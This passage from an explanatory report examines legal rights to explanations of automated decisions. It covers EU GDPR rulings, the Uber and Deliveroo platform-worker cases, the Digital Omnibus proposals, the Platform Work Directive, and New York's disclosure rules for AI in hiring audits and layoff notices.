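Without the missed payment she would score 610 and get the loan. Three more years at the same address would bring her only to 580, and she would have to double her income to €5,000 to reach 600. She should therefore check the missed payment, and if it is a mistake, she can have it corrected and apply again.

The company still chooses what to tell her. The bank could truthfully say that an income of €5,000 would have been enough and leave out the missed payment. That might well breach the ruling, but she would have no way of knowing. Real scores may combine dozens of interacting factors, so there can be many true answers of this kind.

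The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law may not give companies a general right to refuse. This gives the customer a fairer hearing, but she has to be willing to start a case over a €10 phone contract to get it.

### Uber and Ola drivers in court

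Drivers for ride-hailing platforms have had more reason to go to court, because their income depends on the software. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers used their access rights to ask for their data and information on matching, pricing and ratings. Drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian competitor. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems.

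Four other drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges rejected that claim for three of the four drivers and found the human review little more than symbolic. Uber had not given those drivers a hearing, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome.

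The drivers won these judgments using their individual rights, but they needed help from a union and a campaign group to do so. Platform workers have since gained collective rights under a separate EU law, the Platform Work Directive. Later in 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling on deactivations.

### Adding a human reviewer

An organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 can put a person between the software and the decision, which is a kind of leakage. If that person's involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, and the duty to explain its logic may no longer apply either.

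European data protection authorities anticipated this problem in joint guidelines, revised in 2018, which state that a company cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam judges applied much the same test.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a review is real. If the bank refuses 1,000 applicants a day and five reviewers each spend seven hours a day on these files, they have about two minutes per refusal. They might overturn a few obvious errors, but they could hardly look into each applicant's circumstances. The applicant sees only a letter saying that a member of staff made the decision.

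Reviewers may also defer to the software when they have more time. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they got. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in only about 0.6% of cases. The software might usually have been right, so the low rate does not prove that staff simply deferred to it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them.

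The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the duty to explain by adding a human reviewer. If a bank's reviewer in practice follows a credit agency's score, the agency's calculation is itself a solely automated decision, and the agency must provide the explanation. A bank that calculates its own scores is a harder case, because whether its decisions are solely automated depends on what its reviewers do, and only the bank has those records. An authority or a court can demand them, but someone has to complain first.

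### Six years from complaint to fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, summarised the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 by making these decisions solely by automated means, and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations.

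The case began with 171 French drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on their behalf to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. The CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the results:

| Date | Fine | Reason |
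| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failure to inform drivers |
| July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated suspensions and deactivations, and too little information about them |

The drivers therefore waited about six years for a decision on the part of the complaint about the suspensions, which had cost them their income. Anyone Uber suspended in 2018 waited eight years. Uber has appealed, and Sterling notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that appeals by large technology companies take years and often reduce or reverse the fine.

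Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. The CNIL says the decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber also told a Dutch news site that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts by software alone. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless "no longer" was the reporter's wording.

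Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period and omits temporary suspensions, which could also stop a driver from earning. The Dutch authority has not published a total. It based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, so the amount is meant to matter to a company of that size rather than to match the drivers' losses.

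None of the €825 million goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Its founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, was pleased with the decision. The drivers' requests had eventually led to the investigation. As with the American lending data, individuals did little with the information on their own, but an organisation used it to bring in a regulator.

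### How many people use these rights

The GDPR's notices depend on people reading them, and few people read them in full. In a 2019 survey for the European Commission, 13% of people in the EU said they read online privacy statements in full, 47% in part, and 37% never.

People probably overstate how much they read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to sign up to an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it, although it would have taken around half an hour to read. Nearly everyone missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child. Loan applicants have more at stake than these students, but they also want to get through the form.

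Access requests avoid this problem, because anyone who sends one wants the answer, but the replies are often poor. *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann, 2020) covers three rounds of requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps between 2015 and 2019. The companies fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and the share fell between the GDPR's start date and the end of the study. In each round, 19% to 26% of the companies could not be reached or did not reply. App makers are often small, so a bank may do better.

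Insurance pricing is closer to the loan example. For *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues had customers in several European countries ask their insurers how they had set the premiums. The answers varied widely between companies. The study predates the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which ought to have raised the standard for such explanations, but I know of no comparable test since.

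In the Commission's 2019 survey, about four in ten people had heard of the right to have a say when a decision is automated, and fewer than one in ten said they had used it. Low use does not necessarily mean the right is failing, since many people have never faced such a decision or don't know that they have. One person's challenge can also change the rules for everyone, as happened in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases. Still, a company that expects only one in a hundred refused applicants to ask for an explanation has little reason to prepare a good one.

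### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws that it presented as simplification. Three of the changes affect the refused applicant. The EU's member states, meeting in the Council of the European Union, spent most of 2026 rewriting them. The table compares the Commission's version with the Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

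| | Current law | Commission proposal | Council draft, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice (Article 13) | The organisation need not repeat what the person already knows | Adds an exemption for organisations that handle little data and have a clear relationship with the person | Keeps a narrower exemption |
| Access requests (Articles 12 and 15) | The organisation may refuse requests that it can show are manifestly unfounded or excessive | It could also refuse people who use the right for purposes other than protecting their data | It could refuse if it demonstrates an abusive intention |
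| Solely automated decisions (Article 22) | A right not to be subject to them, with exceptions | Allowed if one of the exceptions applies, and for contracts it would not matter that a person could decide instead | Returns to the wording of a right |

The change to notice would barely affect the applicant, because both versions exclude organisations that take solely automated decisions. The bank would still have to inform her. The Council gives a craftsman dealing with his clients as an example of who should benefit.

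The change to access requests could matter a great deal. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand her dental records even if she wanted them for a malpractice claim. The Commission's wording would have let a company refuse such a request, and Uber could have used it against drivers gathering evidence for a lawsuit. It would also have lowered the company's burden of proof and treated overly broad requests as excessive, though a worker who doesn't yet know what data an employer holds can hardly avoid making a broad one.

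The proposal responds to a real problem. Some people send requests hoping for a refusal so that they can demand compensation, and others offer to withdraw a request in return for money. The Council's draft targets these cases and requires the company to prove the requester's intention. It also lists requests made to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", a phrase so vague that an employer facing a lawsuit might try to invoke it.

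The dispute over Article 22 is about when automation is "necessary" for a contract. A loan applicant can currently argue that it was not, because a loan officer could have decided just as well. The Commission wanted to rule out that argument, citing legal certainty. The applicant would keep the right to ask for a person afterwards, but the bank would no longer have to justify automating the initial decision.

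EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the Council's removal of the Commission's new structure for Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The removal may achieve less than it first seemed to, because the explanatory text of the May draft still appears to say that a company can automate a decision even if a human could make it. Explanatory text does not bind courts, but they use it to interpret the articles.

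The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position would simplify how organisations handle "unfounded or excessive" requests and some duties to inform people in low-risk situations. The article does not mention Article 22. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the changes would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

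In June the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council had abandoned simplification and left companies dependent on non-binding guidance. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, objects that moving content from the articles into the explanatory text gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. This objection has some force for Article 22, because companies would have to guess how much weight the explanatory text carries.

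The most detailed criticism of the package comes from the European Trade Union Institute. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four workplace cases that workers or regulators won, including those against Uber and Ola. As Turki reports, they concluded that workers would have had to write more specific requests, fight more refusals and pay for more legal help to get the same information. Uber could also have argued that its automated fraud checks were necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though staff could have done the checks.

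This is a legal forecast by an institute that has taken a side in the dispute, and the Council's changes to access requests would address part of it. The Commission has less evidence to offer in reply because it did not carry out a full impact assessment. Its estimate of up to €5 billion in administrative savings by 2029 covers the whole package, so it does not show how much would come from weakening these rights.

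The existing articles remain in force for now. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that Germany was among those who wanted an impact assessment first. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl expects it to do in February 2027. In March, EU leaders had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026).

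## The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, requires platforms to give information to workers' representatives as well as workers, and to consult the representatives before changing their systems. A worker who sends an access request under the GDPR learns only about her own case.

The directive covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website, as in food delivery, ride-hailing and cleaning. Its third chapter regulates algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or suspend workers. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, by Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

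Most of the directive's chapter on algorithmic management protects everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed, but only employees have a right to consultation. Because platforms usually classify their workers as self-employed, the directive presumes that a person is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers is wrongly classified as self-employed.

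### Unions and algorithms before the directive

In December 2019 three local unions in Bologna sued the delivery company Deliveroo over the software that allocated shifts to its riders. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) reports that the software forecast how many riders Deliveroo would need in the coming week and offered that number of shifts. Riders with the highest scores could book from 11 a.m., and the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. and choose from what was left.

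A rider's score had two parts, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a shift and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start, unless the rider had cancelled at least 24 hours ahead. Participation counted how often the rider was available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

Small differences in score could matter a great deal. Suppose 100 riders each want five shifts a week, but only 400 shifts are available. The 40 riders with the highest scores book first and take 200, the next 40 take the other 200, and the last 20 get nothing. A rider who joins a strike on a booked evening and drops from the second group to the third loses a week's work. She may not be able to tell whether the strike or a quiet week was the cause, but a union could by comparing strikers' booking times before and after the strike.

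On 31 December 2020 the court ruled that the system was discriminatory because it penalised all absences equally, including those for strikes, illness and childcare. The judge counted union activity as a "belief" under anti-discrimination law, which eased the burden of proof and allowed the unions to sue over collective discrimination without identifying individual victims. Deliveroo had to pay compensation and publish the ruling on its website and in a national newspaper.

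The labour lawyer Gabriele Fava thinks the ruling changed little. In *L'ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell'algoritmo* (2021), he points out that Deliveroo had dropped the system in early November 2020, and that the judge relied on potential harm without citing any rider who had lost work. The case therefore does not show how many riders the system hurt. But the obvious place to look for them was Deliveroo's booking records, which the unions did not have. Deliveroo dropped the system almost a year after the unions sued, though a new national agreement with rules on ranking came at about the same time and may also have contributed.

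Spain went further in 2021 by giving works councils, which employees elect to represent them, a right to know the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. The right came in a law on delivery riders but applies to any employer that uses algorithms in employment decisions, according to Parekh and Bell's article for the employment law firm Littler, *EU Platform Work Directive*. There is little evidence of how works councils have used it. The best-known Spanish dispute, in which the authorities are seeking about €450 million from the delivery company Glovo, concerns employment status, so it does not show whether the information helped.

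Since 2022, Italy has required employers to tell workers and their unions about automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them. In 2023 it narrowed the duty to fully automated systems, so it no longer covers decisions that a manager approves, a gap the GDPR also has. A separate Italian rule for self-employed riders forbids platforms from giving them less work because they turned down a delivery.

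### What platforms must disclose

Article 9 closes that gap for platforms, because it covers decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*. A platform must disclose what it monitors (including customers' ratings), what kinds of decision its systems influence, the main parameters and their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment. How much detail it must give, and when, depends on who is receiving it:

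| Recipient | What they receive | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job applicants | A short notice about the systems used in recruitment | Before recruitment starts |
| People working through the platform | A short notice about systems that directly affect them, and full details on request | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full details of all relevant systems | Before the platform uses a system, before such changes, and on request |
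| National authorities | Full details of all relevant systems | On request |

With this notice, a Bologna rider would have known that missing a shift could move her down the booking order, and could have cancelled in time or signed up with another platform. The directive also entitles her to take her ratings with her, which makes leaving easier. A representative who read the full document could have noticed that it made no exception for strikes and asked for one before the system went live. An authority can compare the document with what the software does.

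The platform does not have to publish any of this, so customers, journalists and investors will see it only if a recipient passes it on. Pressure on the platform therefore has to come mainly from workers, their representatives and regulators.

Article 17 also requires platforms to give authorities and representatives platform-wide figures on the number of people working through the platform, their employment status and their terms, updated at least every six months. On request, platforms must also provide average weekly hours and income for regular workers. If those were 30 hours and €210, a union could calculate average pay of €7 an hour and use it in bargaining or a campaign.

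Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work, or to predict whether they will join a union or a strike. It also bars platforms from using these systems to infer characteristics such as health, religion or ethnic origin. The ban protects workers even if none of them reads a notice, but somebody still has to detect breaches. Article 8 helps by requiring platforms to assess the risks of their data processing, consult workers and their representatives, and give the finished assessment to the representatives, who can report any gaps to the data protection authority.

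### Human decisions and reviews

Under Article 10 only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. This rule has none of the GDPR's exceptions.

A person can still approve whatever the software suggests, so the directive requires platforms to employ enough competent people to oversee the systems, let them override decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual decisions have affected people, and send the representatives the results. If the results showed that staff had approved 4,990 of 5,000 proposed suspensions, a union would have good reason to ask what the staff were checking. The directive does not specify that the evaluation must include approval rates.

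Article 11 gives individuals the right to an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform suspends a worker or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker or her representative can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or compensate her.

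Algorithms may often deactivate workers by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. That is roughly one in seven of those surveyed, who may not be typical of platform workers.

These rights work best when there is a single decision to contest. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang 2026) describes freelancers whose invitations from clients gradually stop. The cause could be the ranking software, falling demand or a change in their own profile, but the worker sees only the result. The directive's preamble says that workers should also be able to ask about "the lack of a decision". But to make sense of the answer, a worker needs records of how her ranking changed and how much work was available at the time. Representatives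 with access to the full parameters are better placed to ask for those records.

### Consultation and a private channel

Article 13 requires a platform to inform and consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives can object but cannot veto the decision. Unlike American workers facing a plant closure, they should hear about the change before management has settled it. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the cost, within reason.

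Article 12 also requires consultation on health and safety. Platforms must assess whether their systems put employees at risk and may not use them to apply undue pressure. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. A safety representative can use the risk assessment to challenge a rule that lowers ratings for refusing rides.

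Representatives of self-employed workers have weaker rights. They can obtain the details of the systems and the evaluation results and request reviews for the people they represent, but only to protect personal data. Platforms need not consult them about changes. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) cites an estimate that 93% of platform workers in the EU are formally self-employed. The number of people who benefit from consultation will therefore depend on how well the presumption of employment works.

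Riders and drivers rarely share a workplace, so Article 20 requires platforms to let them contact each other and their representatives privately, through the app or something equally effective. It also forbids platforms to monitor the messages. A suspended driver could use the channel to find out whether others had been suspended that week, and a union could use it to recruit. Platform workers would have more leverage than the villagers in the Ugandan and Indonesian programmes, because the directive also lets representatives bring cases on their behalf. But workers may hesitate to criticise a company through its own app, even though monitoring is banned.

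### Objections from platforms and employers

Companies had already used trade secrecy to resist explaining decisions under the GDPR. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, which reveals much less than the source code would. Disclosing the two parts of the Deliveroo score and its definition of an absence would have been enough to reveal the problem with strikes. Courts can also order a platform to disclose confidential evidence, and must be able to protect it.

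Disclosure may also help workers game the system. For a shift ranking this is mostly harmless, since a rider who works more Friday evenings to raise her score is doing what the platform wants. It is a bigger problem for fraud checks, because a dishonest driver who knows exactly what triggers them can avoid doing it. Wang notes that a separate EU regulation on platforms' business customers lets platforms withhold ranking details that would make manipulation easier. Articles 9 to 11 of the directive have no such exception, so authorities and courts will have to decide how precise the "grounds" for a suspension must be.

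Parekh and Bell call the duty to consult representatives "onerous". To limit costs, the directive exempts platforms with 250 workers or fewer from paying for an expert and lets member states allow small firms to update their figures once a year instead of twice. Human review also raises wage costs, but perhaps not by much. A platform that made 10,000 suspensions a year would pay €150,000 if a reviewer earning €30 an hour spent half an hour on each.

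The most practical objection is that many platforms have no worker representatives to consult. On 28 January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can elect its own works council. In Ireland employers often do not recognise unions, and Parekh and Bell expect many platforms there to inform workers directly, which Article 14 permits. The directive also counts trade unions as representatives, so a union could take on this role if national law allows it. Where no union does, riders will receive a written notice but have nobody to negotiate for them, which leaves them little better off than under the GDPR.

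### Adoption into national law

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). All but Estonia had also met the June deadline for the pay transparency rules.

Haász reports that about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing protections, although the directive forbids this.

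A directive generally does not bind private companies until a state writes it into national law, so a courier in Berlin still has only the GDPR and existing German law. States that miss the deadline risk a fine. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers. In states that have written the platform work rules into law, data protection authorities can fine platforms for breaches of Articles 7 to 11, up to the GDPR's maximum.

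Countries outside the EU may eventually adopt similar rules. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted what Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls the first global treaty with binding standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions.

De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that platforms will have to tell employed and self-employed workers about automated systems before engaging them, and inform their representatives as well. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them, and a review of suspensions and unpaid earnings.

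ILO Convention No. 193 requires "appropriate human involvement" in automated dismissals but does not ban them. De Stefano takes the phrase to mean a person with the power to reverse the outcome. He assisted the workers' side during the negotiations, and employers may read it more loosely. The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, as Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) notes, and by early November none had.

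## Disclosure of AI in hiring and layoffs in New York

The Platform Work Directive covers decisions that software makes or merely supports. New York City's law on hiring software, enforced since July 2023, is narrower and leaves employers to judge whether it applies to them. In March 2025, New York State also began asking employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation contributed. Neither rule has produced much disclosure.

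### Which hiring tools the city law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses AI or statistical methods to score or categorize people or make recommendations about them, if an employer uses the result "to substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It covers only hiring and promotion decisions, so an employer that uses the same software to set pay or choose whom to dismiss does not have to notify anyone under this law.

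The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" in its final rule. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A computer must also have helped choose the inputs and their weights, so a scoring formula that a manager wrote by hand is not covered.

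Suppose a bank shortlists applicants using a software score, their experience and a writing test. The law applies if the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, although the score may still determine who gets many of the interviews.

### The yearly audit and the impact ratio

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but need not look at age or disability. The auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants who move forward, called the selection rate, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. For tools that only give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

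If 200 men and 150 women apply to the bank and the software puts forward 60 men and 27 women, the selection rates are 30% and 18%. The women's impact ratio is

18 ÷ 30 = 0.60.

Federal guidelines from 1978, which the city followed for this calculation, treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum. The bank can keep using the tool as long as it publishes the figure, though a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law.

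The bank may not have to publish its ratio of 0.60. Auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, provided the bank contributes its own. Suppose the other employers had 1,800 male and 1,350 female applicants, and the tool selected 30% of each group. In the pooled data it selected 600 of 2,000 men (30%) and 432 of 1,500 women (28.8%), so the published ratio is 0.96. A woman reading the bank's careers page could not tell that the bank's own ratio was much lower.

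The employer must post a summary of the audit on that page, including the selection rates, the impact ratios and the source of the data. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications the tool will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer need not offer one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have no option except to apply elsewhere.

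Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. A year of daily use without an audit could lead to nearly $550,000 in fines if the city detected it.

### What an employer's silence can mean

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required disclosures from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

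The 373 employers without a published audit may not have used hiring software, may have given it too little weight for the law to apply, or may have broken the law. Their websites look the same in all three cases, so the researchers couldn't estimate how many employers complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer can also say that its recruiters review the software's ranking and decide for themselves, a defence companies have used under the GDPR too.

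Because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of those the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, but an employer with a poor result has good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law never covered it, and in either case the public doesn't see the figure.

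A missing restaurant grade card stands out because the county knows which restaurants exist and inspects them all. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring software, so a missing disclosure is harder to notice. The city could require every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses such software and how much weight it gives the results. An employer that wanted to hide its software would then have to give a false answer, which an inspector could check against its records.

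Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports studied the law from job seekers' perspective. The researchers concluded that applicants can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits, according to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors could not confirm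 these cases, and a website cannot show how much weight recruiters give to a score.

The department had the most trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Applicants can report employers online, but those who never learn that software rejected them have no reason to. A department that waits for complaints will therefore miss the employers that hide the most. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also handled complaints inconsistently, made few checks of its own and reviewed published audits inadequately.

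The department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, made enforcing existing laws a central part of the city's AI strategy. There is no published count yet of what the new approach has found.

### California and Colorado

California and Colorado also tie their notices to how much the software influences a decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, finalised in September 2025, require businesses to notify people, from 1 January 2027, before using software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in important decisions such as hiring and lending. A business doesn't have to give this notice if it leaves the decision to someone who understands the output and can change the result. Colorado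 repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. Its replacement covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, and starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Companies will have to give notice before using such a tool, explain decisions in plain language, and let people correct their data and ask for human review (Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). "Materially influence" sounds broader than New York City's test, but employers still have to judge for themselves whether their tools do so. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties by 1 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*).

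### The box on New York's layoff notices

New York State requires employers to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs, 30 more than federal law requires. Since March 2025 the notice form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. An employer that ticks it must name the technology.

By February 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). The filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all talked about adopting AI. The count was still zero in May. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) again reported none on 3 December, but its phrase "in the year since" the change suggests the figure may date from the spring.

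Companies do blame AI for job cuts elsewhere. The consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 figure was 21% of all cuts.

A zero could still be honest if very few of the New York layoffs involved automation. If 1% of 160 filers had reason to tick the box and all answered truthfully, the chance of seeing no ticks would be

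0.99¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20,

or one in five. If 5% had reason to, it would be about 1 in 3,700. The national 21% is a share of jobs, and a few large companies could account for most of it, so the share of employers involved may be much smaller. It would have to be very small indeed to make the New York record plausible. Some filers probably had reason to tick the box and didn't.

### Why employers leave it blank

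The form gives employers several excuses for not disclosing automation. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state changed the form without amending the law behind it, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the box as mandatory, so even lawyers who advise employers disagree on this point. The state also has not clearly defined "technological innovation or automation", and employers may wonder whether it counts when it was only one cause among several.

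Ticking the box also brings an employer no benefit and may bring bad publicity. Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) reports that Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells software for managing layoffs, told Bloomberg there was "real reputational risk" in blaming AI. A company may be happy to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient but prefer to cite "economic circumstances" on a state form that journalists read. The national count depends on what companies choose to announce, so it could overstate AI's role if they want to look efficient to investors.

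Many job losses never appear on the form. A layoff generally requires notice if it affects at least 25 full-time workers who make up a third of the site, or at least 250 workers. An office of 900 could dismiss 249 people from across its departments without meeting either test. In July 2026 a nurses' union said a Bronx hospital had laid off 12 nurses because of AI (TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026)), too few to require a notice. Molly Kinder, who co-chairs a state commission on AI and work, says office jobs could disappear one or two at a time (LaMantia's *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women* (2026)). Jobs that employers stop filling don't appear either.

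### Wider reporting on AI and jobs

New York's legislature has passed a bill that would close some of these gaps. The AI Labor Information Act would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year how many workers they displaced because of AI, how many hours they cut or added, and which jobs they left unfilled. The state would publish only totals by industry, region and business size, so readers could not identify individual employers. This would spare employers embarrassment over their answers, but it would also remove most of the public pressure on them. The governor had not signed the bill by 27 August, when its sponsors urged her to (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

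Connecticut added AI disclosure to its layoff notices in October 2026, and California will do so in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the California law leaves the size thresholds and penalties unchanged, so, like New York's checkbox, it will not cover small layoffs.

All these rules rely on employers to judge a cause. Consider an insurer with 40 claims clerks that introduces an AI system in a year when sales also fall. Ten clerks leave and the insurer replaces none of them. If asked how many jobs the insurer lost to AI, its managers could defend any answer from zero to ten, and an inspector would struggle to prove them wrong. A factory's report of its chemical releases is also an estimate, but there is a physical quantity to check it against.

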